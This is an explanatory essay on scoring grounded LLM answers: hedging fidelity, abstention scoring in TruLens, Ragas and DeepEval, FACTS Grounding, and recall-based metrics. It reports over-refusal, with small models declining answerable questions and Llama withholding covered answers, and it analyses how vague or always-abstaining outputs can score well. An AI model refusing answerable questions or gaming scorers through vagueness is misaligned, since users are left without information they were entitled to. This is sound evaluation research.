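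Some hedging expresses no particular doubt. *Saying More Than They Know* (Bakhshi, 2026) distinguishes markers that tie a claim to evidence or likelihood from "performed hesitancy", which sounds uncertain without limiting the claim. A remark that the issue is complex might be an example. Performed hesitancy was twice as dense in 75 essays by language models as in human essays. The prompts told the models to engage honestly with uncertainty, though, which may explain some of the difference.

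### When dropping the hedge is the error

A grounded answer should express as much confidence as its source does, however confident the model is. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) used a language model to look for hedges in journal articles and found them in nearly all articles in most fields. A correct summary of such an article has to keep its hedges.

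Models often fail to preserve a source's hedges when they paraphrase it. In *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026), one radiology report gave lung disease as a possible explanation for extra space behind a patient's breastbone, but the model's paraphrase stated it as the cause. A doctor who relied on the paraphrase might start treating a disease that the patient doesn't have.

Belem and colleagues had five models rewrite single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. When asked to paraphrase a scientific finding, the models changed its level of certainty in between 37.5% and 64% of outputs. When they rewrote the finding as newspaper copy, the figure reached 75% for two of them. Most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the certainty as to lower it. Models also tend to make firmer claims when a source covers only part of a question. Repeated paraphrasing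 can increase the effect. In the medical material, a Claude 4.5 model had raised the certainty of 20% of the sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five.

Models also drop limits on quantity and scope. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They checked whether the summaries turned quantified results into general statements, moved past-tense findings into the present tense, or turned descriptions into recommendations. The first change was the most common. For articles that human experts had also summarized, the models' summaries had nearly five times the odds of containing a broad generalization. Asking the models to avoid inaccuracies made the problem worse. The models date from March 2025 or earlier, and the Claude models did much better than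 the rest.

The two studies disagree about whether making a model's output less random helps. Peters and Chin-Yee found far fewer broad generalizations when they turned off most of the randomness, while Belem and colleagues found that always choosing the most likely next word distorted certainty more. They measured different things in different models, so both results could be right, but neither setting is a dependable fix.

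All this is a strong argument against scorers that remove hedges. Removing "may" turns "the drug may shorten recovery" into "the drug shortens recovery", so if the source says "may", the scorer gives a faithful summary and an overstated one the same score.

### A test for faithful hedging

A hedge is faithful if it leaves the claim as strong as the source, and evasive if it makes the claim weaker. A scorer can usually tell which it is by checking the claim against the source with and without the hedge.

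- If the source supports the claim even without the hedge, the hedge is evasive.
- If the source supports only the hedged version, the hedge is faithful.
- If the source supports neither version, the claim is unsupported and the hedge doesn't rescue it.

The answer "The drug may shorten recovery for some patients" is evasive if the source reports a drop from 9 days to 7, faithful if the source also says "may", and unsupported if the source doesn't mention recovery. "Evasive" describes the effect on the reader, not intent. An answer that overstates the source has no hedge to remove, and an ordinary entailment check should catch it.

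This test misses differences of degree. If the source says "probably" and the answer says "possibly", the source supports only the hedged version, so the answer passes even though it is weaker than the source. Catching this requires comparing their strength directly. Belem and colleagues show a judge model the two texts without saying which is the original, and ask which expresses the main finding with more certainty. They then swap the order and ask again. They validated this only for pairs that make the same underlying claim, so a scorer has to check first that the source and answer do. It should probably also ignore small differences, because the human judges in the validation study agreed only weakly with one another.

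Attributions need a separate check, since removing one changes what the claim is about. The answer should credit the statement to whoever makes it in the source.

Instructions for judges differ in how well they cover evasive hedges. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) labels a summary faithful only if it keeps the claim's original strength, and has a separate label for weakened claims. The checklist in *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) has six questions about certainty, but four of them cover only overstatement. Only one, about whether words like "likely" and "possible" match the source, would clearly catch an unnecessary "may".

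A weaker claim may be right when there is good reason to doubt the source. Sources can also be inconsistent. A paper's abstract might say that a drug shortens recovery while its discussion says only that it may, and a judge that compared a careful summary with the abstract alone would wrongly call the summary evasive.

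## Statements that the source does not contain the answer

If a user asks what the drug in the invented trial costs, the best answer is "The document does not give a price," because the three-sentence source covers only enrollment, recovery time and nausea. A strict entailment check would fail this answer, while some other scorers would give it full marks without checking whether it is true.

### Why silence is hard to check

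A text rarely entails that it lacks a piece of information. If a text entails a claim, it still entails that claim after someone adds another sentence. Adding "A course of treatment costs $40" to the source contradicts none of the original three sentences, but it makes the statement that the source doesn't give the price false, so those three sentences never entailed that statement. The exception is a text that describes its own limits, such as a trial report that includes the sentence "This report does not cover prices."

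"The document does not give a price" is a claim about the document, whereas the document's own sentences are about the drug and the trial. The claim is true if the source does not entail any possible answer to the question. One good sentence is enough to support an ordinary claim, but confirming an abstention requires searching the whole source, because a single sentence that gives the answer would make the abstention false.

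Scorers that compare sentences one pair at a time can't check whether the source lacks an answer. The scorer by Laban and colleagues, for example, matches each summary sentence to the document sentence that best supports it. No sentence supports "The document does not give a price", so a correct abstention would probably score about as low as a false one. A judge model that reads the whole source alongside the question can do better if instructed to look for an answer.

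The judge also needs a rule for what counts as an answer. The trial report doesn't give the percentage of patients who stopped because of nausea, but it does give the count, 12 out of 240, which is 5%. Whether "The document does not say" is true depends on whether the rule allows simple arithmetic. If a search system retrieves five passages from a long manual but misses the one with the answer, a model may correctly state that the passages don't contain it, and the mistake is in the search.

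The wording of an abstention also affects how it should be scored. "I don't know" is a statement about the model, so it can't be checked against a source. "The drug has no known interactions" is a claim about the drug, and a document that doesn't mention interactions doesn't support it. A scorer should treat it as an ordinary unsupported claim, even though it sounds like an abstention.

### Correct, false and partial abstention

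An abstention is correct if the source lacks the answer and false if the source contains it.

| | Model answers | Model abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Source contains the answer | Supported or unsupported, depending on the claims | False abstention |
| Source lacks the answer | Unsupported, even if true | Correct abstention |

A false abstention can cause harm. A patient who is wrongly told that a document does not mention side effects may stop looking for them, and only someone who checks the document will find the error.

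Many questions have several parts, and the source may answer only some of them. If the user asks how well the drug works and what it costs, a good reply gives the drop from 9 days to 7 and says that the document has no price. This is a partial abstention, and a scorer that labels each response as either an answer or an abstention will record only one of its two parts.

In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don’t Know?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues define false abstention by what the model could have answered correctly, rather than by what the source contains. In their example, a model is asked when the 2022 Winter Olympics end, and the retrieved passage covers only a bobsled event. The model answers "I don't know", although it could have given the correct date. They call this over-refusal, but by the source-based definition it is a correct abstention. Their definition makes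 more sense for a general assistant, but a tool that must answer only from a company's documents should abstain here.

When all ten retrieved passages were irrelevant, two small models, Qwen-2.5-7B and LLaMA-3.1-8B, refused many more of the questions they could otherwise answer reliably.

### How evaluation toolkits score abstentions

TruLens is an open-source toolkit for evaluating systems that answer from retrieved passages. Snowflake's *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for the RAG Triad Metrics* includes the prompts for its judge models, which score from 0 to 3. Under these prompts, an answer that admits not knowing should get the maximum of 3 for groundedness, while "I don't know" and refusals should get 0 for answer relevance.

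One argument for this split is that a user who reads both scores can see that an abstention invented nothing and didn't answer the question. But neither prompt includes a check for whether the source contains the answer. "The document does not mention side effects" should get a 3 and a 0 whether or not the document mentions them, so the scores can't distinguish a correct abstention from a false one.

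The groundedness rule also covers "statements of doubt", which a judge could take to include "I'm not certain, but the drug prevents migraines", even if the source doesn't support that claim. And because the toolkit averages over sentences, an abstention can raise the score of an unsupported answer. Two unsupported sentences average 0, but adding "The document gives no further details" would raise the average to 0.33.

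Snowflake reports how well these judges agree with labeled data. For answer relevance, the test set consisted of correct answers and answers shuffled between questions, so the results provide little evidence about how the judges score abstentions.

According to its current documentation, TruLens still counts abstentions as grounded by default. It also removes trivial statements before scoring and gives a score of 0.0 if nothing is left. A reply that says only "I don't know" would therefore get 0 if TruLens removes it as trivial, and the maximum score otherwise.

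Ragas has no stated rule for abstentions. Its formula counts a claim as supported only if a judge can infer it from the retrieved text, so a strict judge will fail "The document does not give a price" for the reason given above. Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, ran the metric on 20 responses he had labeled by hand. All 20 scored below 1, including five he had judged free of unsupported claims. The metric had counted "I don't have that information" as unsupported, along with advice and arithmetic on figures from the source. No cut-off score separated the five clean responses from the others.

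Treating any score below 1 as a warning matched Mohammadi's labels on 15 of the 20 responses, but flagging every response would have done the same. He concludes that such metrics are unsuitable where the source is deliberately incomplete and withholding an answer is correct. He doesn't consider this a flaw in the metric, which measures whether a response stays within its source. The test used only 20 responses and one judge model, so it shows that the problem exists but not how common it is.

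DeepEval's default rule is nearly the opposite, since a claim passes unless it contradicts the source. "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it should pass if the extraction step treats it as a claim. But "The document does not mention side effects" conflicts with a document that mentions nausea, so DeepEval might catch some false abstentions that a TruLens judge would score highly.

An invented answer can score as well as an abstention. In *Known Pitfall in DeepEval Faithfulness Metric*, a programmer writing as eyanpen describes a system that gave a detailed answer about mobile network procedures when the retrieved text was little more than tables of contents. The judge marked all 20 claims "idk", meaning that the text contained nothing relevant to them, and the answer scored 1.00. Turning on the option to penalize ambiguous claims would have lowered the score to 0.00, but that option could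 also penalize an honest abstention if the judge marks it "idk" too.

DeepEval's documentation is inconsistent on this point. It defines a claim as truthful if nothing contradicts it, but according to its FAQ, the metric rewards only supported claims. A newer mode replaces the usual judge with a model called Jev, which scores the response as a whole. Half the score depends on whether the source supports every claim, a quarter on whether the response is free of contradictions, and a quarter on how much of it is grounded. With those weights, an answer with no support and no contradictions would score about 0.25, compared with 1.00 by default.

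Relevance scorers are much more consistent with one another. The judge prompt in Langfuse's *Answer relevance evaluation for LLM applications* marks "I don't know" as not relevant even when declining was appropriate, but it records refusals in a separate field, so an analyst can later check which were correct. AutoRAG-Research's *Response Relevancy*, which copies the logic of a Ragas metric, has a model write questions the response might be answering and compares them with the user's question. If the model flags the response as noncommittal every time, the score is 0.

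### A pilot with partly covered questions

The 20 responses come from a pilot in which Mohammadi tested how models handle questions that the source only partly answers. He wrote five scenarios about UK immigration, international education and software tools, each with a three-part question. One question was whether a visa applicant must pay the health surcharge, whether healthcare is then free, and whether family members are covered.

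Each scenario came with six versions of the reference material, for 30 cases in total. Three versions covered one part, two covered two parts, and one covered everything. Some partial versions contained a trap. For example, one included the facts that applicants pay the surcharge and that their dependants have the same entitlement, but not what the payment buys. A model might answer that healthcare is free for the whole family, which the material doesn't support.

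Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B answered each case five times, giving 150 responses and 450 parts per run. In the default condition, the models received the material without being told to stay within it. In the second, they were told in two added sentences to answer only from the material and to say so when it didn't cover part of the question. Mohammadi counts the two sentences as a single instruction. Claude Haiku 4.5 also served as the judge of each part.

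| Share of parts | Haiku, default | Haiku, instructed | Llama, default | Llama, instructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncovered, but the model made a claim | 0.71 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| Covered and answered, with an unsupported claim added | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Covered, but the model withheld the answer | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| All parts, handled correctly | 0.54 | 0.99 | 0.44 | 0.87 |

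These shares exclude refusals for safety or policy reasons, which made up 12% of parts in Llama's default run and 2% or less in the other runs.

The instruction almost eliminated the invented answers, which shows that both models could abstain. The default figures therefore reflect how the models behave without instructions on how to use the material. With the instruction, Llama also began withholding 7% of the answers that the material did contain, while the judge detected no such loss for Haiku.

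As a baseline for the last row of the table, a model that withheld every answer would handle 0.44 of the parts correctly, because 200 of the 450 parts in each run were uncovered. Llama's default score is also 0.44, but the two models would differ sharply in the other three rows. The baseline model would score 0.00 for both kinds of unsupported claim and 1.00 for withheld answers.

Most of the errors that remained after the instruction were claims stated more strongly than in the source. According to one source, many job sites prohibit bots, but a model answered "No". In another case, most programmes required a score of 6.5, and a model gave 6.5 as the required score. These errors often came from reducing a qualified statement to a yes-or-no answer or a single number. They are harder to spot than invented facts because most of their content comes from the source.

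They are also hard to judge. Mohammadi labeled three samples of 30 parts without seeing the judge's verdicts. He and the judge agreed on 28 of 30 parts under early rules that had no category for added claims, and on 18 after he introduced that category. With clearer rules and a new sample, he agreed with the Haiku judge on 20 parts and with a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, on 22. Some disagreements were his own mistakes and others were borderline, but the judges also missed claims that the models had strengthened.

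When Sonnet judged the same responses, the rate of added claims in the instructed runs rose from 0.02 to 0.17 for Haiku and from 0.08 to 0.19 for Llama. The rates for uncovered parts rose only slightly, to 0.02 for Haiku and 0.09 for Llama. Both judges' scores therefore support the finding that the instruction stops models from filling gaps, but Sonnet's scores don't support the finding that instructed models seldom overstate the material.

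The ranking of the two models also depended on the judge. By default, Haiku handled 10 percentage points more of the parts correctly than Llama according to the Haiku judge (95% interval 1 to 19 more), but 2 points fewer according to Sonnet (11 fewer to 8 more). The Haiku judge might have favored its own answers, but it was lenient toward both models, and the data can't separate favoritism from general leniency.

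This is a very small study. One person wrote all 30 cases, made the rules and did the hand labeling. Both judges belong to the same family, and both tested models are small and no longer new. Haiku's near-perfect instructed score also suggests that the cases are too easy to separate strong models. The rules also count silence about an uncovered part of a question as correct. A model that ignores the question about healthcare therefore gets the same credit as one that tells the user the material doesn't cover it, though a user would much prefer the second.

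### Scoring an abstention against the source

The obvious remedy is to check whether the source can answer the question before scoring an abstention. TruLens offers a second version of its groundedness measure that does this, with the question as an extra input. An abstention gets a low score if the source can answer the question and counts as grounded if it can't. According to TruLens' *Feedback Template Reference*, this version uses one prompt to detect abstentions and another to judge answerability. An error in either step can reverse the score, so both need testing.

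*Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions* (Song, Sim and colleagues, 2024) presents Trust-Score, a metric that accounts for whether a question is answerable. Each test question comes with a list of claims that a good answer should contain. A question counts as answerable if the retrieved documents entail at least one of them. Otherwise, the right response is a refusal.

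Trust-Score averages three components:

Trust-Score = (refusal and answering score + claim coverage score + citation score) ÷ 3

The first component treats refusing and answering as separate detection tasks. For refusals, precision is the share of the model's refusals that were correct, and recall is the share of unanswerable questions that it refused. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. The metric calculates a similar F1 for answering and averages the two F1 scores. The second component measures how many of the expected claims the model states, counting only those that the documents support. It averages this coverage once over the questions the model answered and once over all the answerable ones, then combines the two averages. A model that answers a single easy question and refuses everything else does well on the first average and badly on the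 second. The third component checks whether the citations support the statements they are attached to.

Trust-Score counts a question as answerable if the documents support even one claim, so a question with three parts is answerable when the documents cover only one of them. Under the sufficient-context labels of Joren and colleagues (2025), as Mohammadi explains, a source that covers only part of what is needed counts as insufficient. A reply that refused the whole question would therefore be a false abstention under Trust-Score and a correct one under the sufficient-context labels. Joren and colleagues left finer scoring to later work. A newer benchmark by Zhang and Wu (2026), which Mohammadi also summarizes, grades evidence in five levels and includes a category for partial support, but it still scores one answer per question. Judging each part separately avoids the conflict, provided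 someone can divide the question sensibly.

Labelling whether a source answers a question takes a lot of work if people have to read every source. In *Know Or Not*, Foo, Prasad and Khoo (2025) avoid most of this work by deliberately withholding the answer. A language model splits a document into single facts and writes a question and answer for each. Filters remove questions that resemble one another. The test then hides one question-and-answer pair, asks that question, and draws the tested model's context from the remaining pairs. Since the context should no longer contain the answer, the model should abstain.

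In a sample test, a model was asked which Apollo mission lasted longest and given context about other missions. It correctly named Apollo 17, but from memory, so it failed the test, which required it to abstain. Foo and colleagues check factual accuracy separately for such cases. Their filters compare wording and meaning, so they could miss two differently worded facts that together imply the hidden answer. Running each question again with the missing fact restored would also measure how often the model abstains when the context contains the answer, with little extra effort.

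### What an always-abstaining model scores

The scoring convention can decide which model ranks first. In a hypothetical test of 100 questions, the source contains the answers to 60. A selective model answers 50 of those and wrongly abstains on the other 10. On the 40 unanswerable questions, it abstains 30 times and invents 10 answers.

| | Answers | Abstains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source contains the answer | 50 | 10 | 60 |
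| Source lacks the answer | 10 | 30 | 40 |

The next table compares it with a model that always abstains and one that always answers. For simplicity, every answer to an answerable question has full support and scores 1, and every answer to an unanswerable question scores 0.

| Convention | Selective | Always abstains | Always answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every abstention gets 1 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
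| Every abstention gets 0 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| Leave abstentions out | 0.83 | No score | 0.60 |
| Abstention gets 1 only if the source lacks the answer | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Average of refusal F1 and answering F1 | 0.79 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

If every abstention gets full marks, as in the default TruLens measure, the model that never answers comes first. Scoring every abstention 0 puts the model that invents 40 answers ahead of the selective one. Leaving abstentions out puts the selective model ahead, but its score would be the same if it also abstained on 40 of the questions it now answers correctly and reduced its invented answers in the same proportion. Only the last two conventions require knowing what the source contains. A scorer that penalized only contradictions could give all three models 1.00.

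Even with an answerability check, a simple accuracy score depends on the share of unanswerable questions in the test set. In the three main sets that Song, Sim and colleagues used, 338 of 948, 705 of 1,000 and 793 of 1,000 questions are unanswerable, so a model that always abstained would be 36%, 71% and 79% accurate. The average of its two F1 scores would be lower, at 0.26, 0.41 and 0.44, but would still rise with the share of unanswerable questions. If its coverage and citation scores counted as zero, its overall Trust-Score would be between 0.09 and 0.15.

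Reporting two separate rates avoids this problem: the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains, and the share of answerable questions on which it abstains (false abstentions). For the selective model, these are 75% and 17%. For a model that always abstains, both are 100%, whatever the mix of answerable and unanswerable questions. How many false abstentions are worth accepting to avoid one invented answer depends on the use. A scoring scheme can make that choice explicit by assigning a value to each outcome.

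*GaRAGe* (Sorodoc, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) measured the first rate on a benchmark of 2,366 questions and more than 35,000 retrieved passages that people had labeled for relevance. When none of the passages was relevant, no model tested deflected, or declined to answer for lack of information, more than 31% of the time. The models tended to summarize whatever passages they received. This result fits the default runs in the pilot, where models filled most gaps, but it seems to conflict with the over-refusal that Zhou and colleagues found. The definitions explain part of the difference, because a model can decline many questions it could have answered from memory and still answer most of the questions that its passages leave open. The models and questions also differed.

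The pilot showed that instructions also affect how often a model abstains, so an abstention rate depends on the prompt as much as on the model. However, Mohammadi cites a 2026 study by Setiawan in which telling small models to abstain worked well when the evidence was missing but failed when it was misleading.

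## Checking that an answer responds to the question and covers what matters

A model can avoid a question without abstaining. When a user asks why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, the model can reply, "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." The company's financial report would support that sentence, but the sentence doesn't explain why revenue fell. An eligibility check can catch such a reply by testing whether it addresses the request. A coverage score counts how many of the important facts the reply states.

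### How FACTS Grounding disqualifies answers

The revenue example comes from FACTS Grounding, a benchmark by Jacovi and colleagues in which a response fails if it contains even one unsupported claim. The benchmark has 1,719 tasks, 860 public and 859 private. Each task combines a document of up to 32,000 tokens (word fragments), a request that can be answered from the document, and an instruction to use only that document. Hired raters wrote the requests, which include questions, summaries and rewrites. The researchers removed tasks that called for creative writing, mathematics or expert knowledge.

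Google DeepMind (2024) uses GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge each response twice. As quality judges, the models check whether the response fulfils the request, and as grounding judges, they check it against the document. To judge quality, each model lists the request's instructions, including implied ones, and ranks them by importance. It then checks whether the response meets each one, using a second "baseline" response for comparison, and reports no issues, minor issues or major issues.

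A response becomes ineligible only if all three judges report major issues. It then counts as inaccurate, even if the document supports every word of it. The table shows each model's score before and after this step.

| Model | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 85.8% | 82.9% | −2.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental | 85.6% | 83.6% | −2.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 82.7% | 80.0% | −2.7 |
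| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.2% | 79.4% | −2.8 |
| GPT-4o | 79.8% | 78.8% | −1.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 75.3% | 74.2% | −1.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 72.2% | 71.0% | −1.2 |
| o1-mini | 62.5% | 62.0% | −0.5 |
| o1-preview | 62.1% | 61.7% | −0.4 |

Jacovi and colleagues describe the reduction as 1% to 5%, but these averages fell by only 0.4 to 2.9 points. The only change in rank was a swap between the top two models, which is within the margin of error of nearly two points either way for each model.

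Such small changes could mean that the models seldom gave evasive answers, or that the check missed most of them. Disqualifying an evasive answer also changed nothing if it had already failed for containing an unsupported claim. The researchers' own tests suggest that the check missed many evasive answers. They compared each quality judge with human labels on 450 responses, and the error rates imply that a third of these responses belonged to the class the judges had to detect. That class is almost certainly the ineligible responses, since otherwise the judges would have rejected most of the good ones. On this reading, Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed 63% of the ineligible responses, Gemini 1.5 Pro 74% and GPT-4o 81%. Because all three judges must agree to disqualify a response, the combined check could have caught no more than 19%.

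The judges' accuracy was between 67% and 70%, and calling every response eligible would have scored 67%. Jacovi and colleagues chose the lenient eligibility rule because they wanted the benchmark to measure grounding and filter out only the worst responses. The benchmark does both, but it offers little protection against a model that has learned to be vague.

Vagueness is particularly hard to catch because the quality judges decide whether an answer is good enough without seeing the document. The researchers tried showing them the document as well as the request, but all three judges did better overall without it. If an answer gives one reason for the fall in revenue and the document gives five, a judge can learn of the other four only from the baseline response.

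### Version 2 and the current standings

In December 2025, Google DeepMind updated FACTS Grounding and made it part of a larger suite of factuality tests, described in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025). The update kept the same tasks and two judgments, but revised the grounding prompt and replaced the three judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. If it also kept the rule that every judge must agree, disqualifying a response now takes two votes instead of three.

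On 320 responses with human labels, the new grounding judges had a macro-F1 of about 65% with the new prompt, and the old ones had 53% to 60% with the old prompt. Macro-F1 averages a judge's F1 on grounded and ungrounded responses. A judge that passed everything would have scored about 44%, so the new judges are better but still not very good.

They are also stricter. With the new prompt, GPT-5 passed only 73% of the responses that people considered grounded. This probably explains much of the drop in the leading score, from 83.6% in the first version to 74.2% a year later, even though the models had improved. Scores from the two versions aren't comparable.

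Kaggle, Google's data science competition platform, holds the private tasks and runs the tests, according to Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025). At launch, Gemini 2.5 Pro led the grounding test with 74.2%, ahead of the newer Gemini 3 Pro at 69.0%. By March 25, 2026, GPT-5.2 led with 76.17%, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026). Several newer models have come out since, so the lead may have changed again.

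### What a yes-or-no check can't catch

The generic answer in the drug-trial example is "Recovery was faster with the drug. Some patients had side effects." It responds to both halves of the question, and a quality judge might well call its vagueness a minor issue, which isn't enough to disqualify it. The source supports both sentences, so the answer passes and ties with the one that gives the figures.

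A yes-or-no eligibility check also gives no credit for anything beyond what an answer needs to pass. If each claim is independently 90% likely to be right, a three-claim answer passes the grounding check about 73% of the time, compared with 35% for a ten-claim answer. Even if the long answer is always eligible, the short one is more likely to pass both checks as long as it is eligible more than 48% of the time. Short answers can easily reach that rate with judges as lenient as those in the first version.

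Relevance scores that compare an answer with the question have a similar weakness, because an answer can stay on topic and say almost nothing. A developer who averages relevance and grounding scores can also miss an answer that fails one of them. In AWS's example about the capital of Japan, the reply about London is grounded but irrelevant, while "Tokyo" would be relevant but ungrounded if the source never mentioned it. Averaging would give both answers about 0.5. Setting a minimum for each score, as AWS allows, blocks both.

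Eligibility and relevance checks can also penalize correct abstentions. A check that automatically fails "I don't know", as TruLens's relevance prompt does, needs an exception for questions with no answer in the source. FACTS Grounding doesn't have this problem because every request can be answered from its document.

### Recall and F1

Coverage, or recall, turns the yes-or-no question into a matter of degree:

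recall = key facts stated correctly ÷ all key facts

F1 combines recall with precision:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

An answer with a precision of 1 and a recall of 0 gets an F1 of 0, whereas an ordinary average would give it 0.5.

The table applies both formulas to the drug-trial answers, using the same two key facts and ideal scorer as before. Strict recall counts a key fact only if the answer gives the figures, while lenient recall accepts the general point.

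| Answer | Precision | Strict recall | Strict F1 | Lenient recall | Lenient F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific and correct | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Specific, one wrong number | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.67 |
| Only the sentence on recovery | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Generic | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Hedged | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| "The trial enrolled 240 adults." | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
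| "The document does not say." | 0 or undefined | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The sentence about enrollment correctly earns no credit on either count. But adding recall to a scorer doesn't remove the advantage of vague answers if the judge accepts "faster" as stating the fact.

The strict count has a cost too, because it ranks the answer with the wrong number above the generic one. F1 treats precision and recall as equally important. Where a false statement does more damage than a missing one, a weighted version is a better choice:

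F_β = (1 + β²) × precision × recall ÷ (β² × precision + recall)

Setting β to 0.5 favors precision. The score of the answer that contains only the correct sentence about recovery rises from 0.67 to 0.83, while the answer with the wrong number stays at 0.5. Under the strict count, the generic answer scores 0 for any β.

### What to divide by

Calculating precision requires only the answer and the source, but calculating recall also requires a list of the facts that matter, or at least their number. F1@K, which Wei and colleagues introduced alongside the scorer SAFE in 2024, uses a fixed number, K. The developer sets K to the number of supported facts a good answer should contain, and recall is the number of supported claims divided by K.

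Without a cap, this "recall" can exceed 1. If K were 2, an answer with three supported claims would have a recall of 1.5, and an F1 of 1.2 if all its claims were supported. SAFE avoids this by capping recall at 1. Capped recall still doesn't measure the share of important facts that an answer includes, because nobody has specified which facts are important. With K set to 2, the generic answer about the drug gets a perfect score for its two supported sentences, and "The trial enrolled 240 adults" gets 0.67. With K set to 10, even the specific correct answer gets 0.33. F1@K does discourage very short answers, which may be all a developer needs if another check removes trivial claims.

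The alternative is to list the facts an answer should contain, as Trust-Score does with its expected claims. People can write such a list for almost any question, and in a few domains a program can produce one.

### Rubrics written by people

FACTS Multimodal, another part of Google DeepMind's suite, tests answers to roughly 1,500 questions about images. Cheng and colleagues had annotators write a rubric for each question, listing essential facts that a satisfactory answer needs and non-essential facts that are relevant but not required. A judge model then gives a coverage verdict, based on how many essential facts the response includes, and a no-contradiction verdict, based on whether anything in it conflicts with the rubric, the image or common knowledge. A response counts as accurate only if it passes both.

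In one example, the user shows a picture of a locomotive and asks what it is and when it was introduced. The rubric lists two essential facts, the train's identity and the year 1949. The response identified the train but gave 1939 for the model line and 1945 for the locomotive itself, so it covered one of the two facts and contradicted the rubric. Another response described a mural and covered all four essential facts, but it failed because it said the artist's signature was white when it is black.

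Requiring responses to pass both the contradiction and coverage checks changes which models look best. GPT-5.1 avoided contradictions more often than Gemini 3 Pro (65.0% of responses against 57.3%), but Gemini 3 Pro passed on coverage more often (68.4% against 58.3%). Accuracy is the share of responses that pass both checks, so subtracting it from a model's pass rate on one check gives the share that passed only that check.

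| Share of responses | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Passed both | 41.8% | 46.1% |
| No contradiction, but too few essential facts | 23.2% | 11.2% |
| Enough essential facts, but a contradiction | 16.5% | 22.3% |
| Failed both | 18.5% | 20.4% |

The responses in the second row would pass a check for errors alone, but a reader would find them incomplete. GPT-5.1 gave about twice as many of these as Gemini 3 Pro. High coverage doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Grok 4 passed on coverage in 57.8% of its responses, nearly as often as GPT-5.1, but it avoided contradictions in only 32.0%, and its accuracy was 25.7%.

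The scoring behind these figures is more lenient than it looks. The judge estimates the share of essential facts that a response includes, and Cheng and colleagues turn that share into a pass or fail with a threshold of 0.5. A response can therefore pass on coverage while omitting much of what the annotators considered essential. The no-contradiction verdict penalizes only conflicts, so an invented detail passes if it doesn't conflict with the rubric, the image or common knowledge.

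The coverage judge is only moderately reliable. Its estimates of the share of essential facts a response covered had a rank correlation of 0.64 with human estimates. When it failed a response for coverage, people agreed about 65% of the time, so some of the 23.2% in the table were probably adequate.

Rubrics also depend on what the annotators thought mattered. For the mural, they marked the white brick wall as essential and the shrubs in front of it as non-essential. This is reasonable, but other annotators could have chosen differently, which would have changed the scores.

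### A complete list of facts

The Formula 1 benchmark by Santillana contains 7,253 decisions from 157 races over eight seasons. Many are undercuts, in which a driver tries to gain time on a rival by stopping for new tires first, or overcuts, in which the driver stops later. The key facts for an undercut or overcut are the two drivers' pit laps, the type of move, whether it worked and how much time it gained. For a decision about tires, they include the number of stops, the laps on which the driver stopped, the types of tire and the finishing position.

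A language model extracted the claims from each explanation, and a program compared them with the timing data. In one case, gpt-5.4-mini wrote that Max Verstappen's overcut on George Russell had failed, when the data showed it had worked. The data supported six of the explanation's eight claims, for a precision of 0.75. Santillana then counted how many of the key facts the explanation stated.

The comparison of models used a sample of 207 decisions. The table gives the results in English and Portuguese.

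| Model | English precision | English recall | English F1 | Portuguese precision | Portuguese recall | Portuguese F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| claude-sonnet-4-6 | 0.897 | 0.730 | 0.805 | 0.815 | 0.844 | 0.829 |
| grok-4.3 | 0.878 | 0.838 | 0.858 | 0.887 | 0.462 | 0.608 |
| gpt-5.5 | 0.861 | 0.528 | 0.654 | 0.886 | 0.511 | 0.648 |
| gemini-2.5-pro | 0.824 | 0.469 | 0.598 | 0.855 | 0.483 | 0.617 |
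| gpt-5.4-mini | 0.820 | 0.420 | 0.555 | 0.850 | 0.493 | 0.624 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.818 | 0.763 | 0.790 | 0.855 | 0.495 | 0.627 |

Santillana's main example is grok-4.3 in Portuguese, which had the highest precision and the lowest F1. This reversal doesn't hold in the other languages. In English, the same model had the highest F1 of the six, and in Spanish it had the highest precision and the second-highest F1.

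Even in Portuguese, the reversal depends on very small differences. The model's precision was 0.001 higher than gpt-5.5's, and its F1 was 0.009 below the next-lowest. Weighting precision more heavily than recall (β = 0.5) moves the model from last place to third.

Other differences in the table are much larger and support the general point better. In Portuguese, claude-sonnet-4-6 had the lowest precision but the highest F1 by a wide margin, because it covered 84% of the key facts and no other model covered more than about half. A buyer who looked only at precision would have ruled it out. In English, DeepSeek-V3.2 was last on precision and third on F1.

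The English ranking needs some caution because the content filter removed the same 71 English cases for grok-4.3 and DeepSeek-V3.2. These two models were therefore tested on a different set of decisions from the other four.

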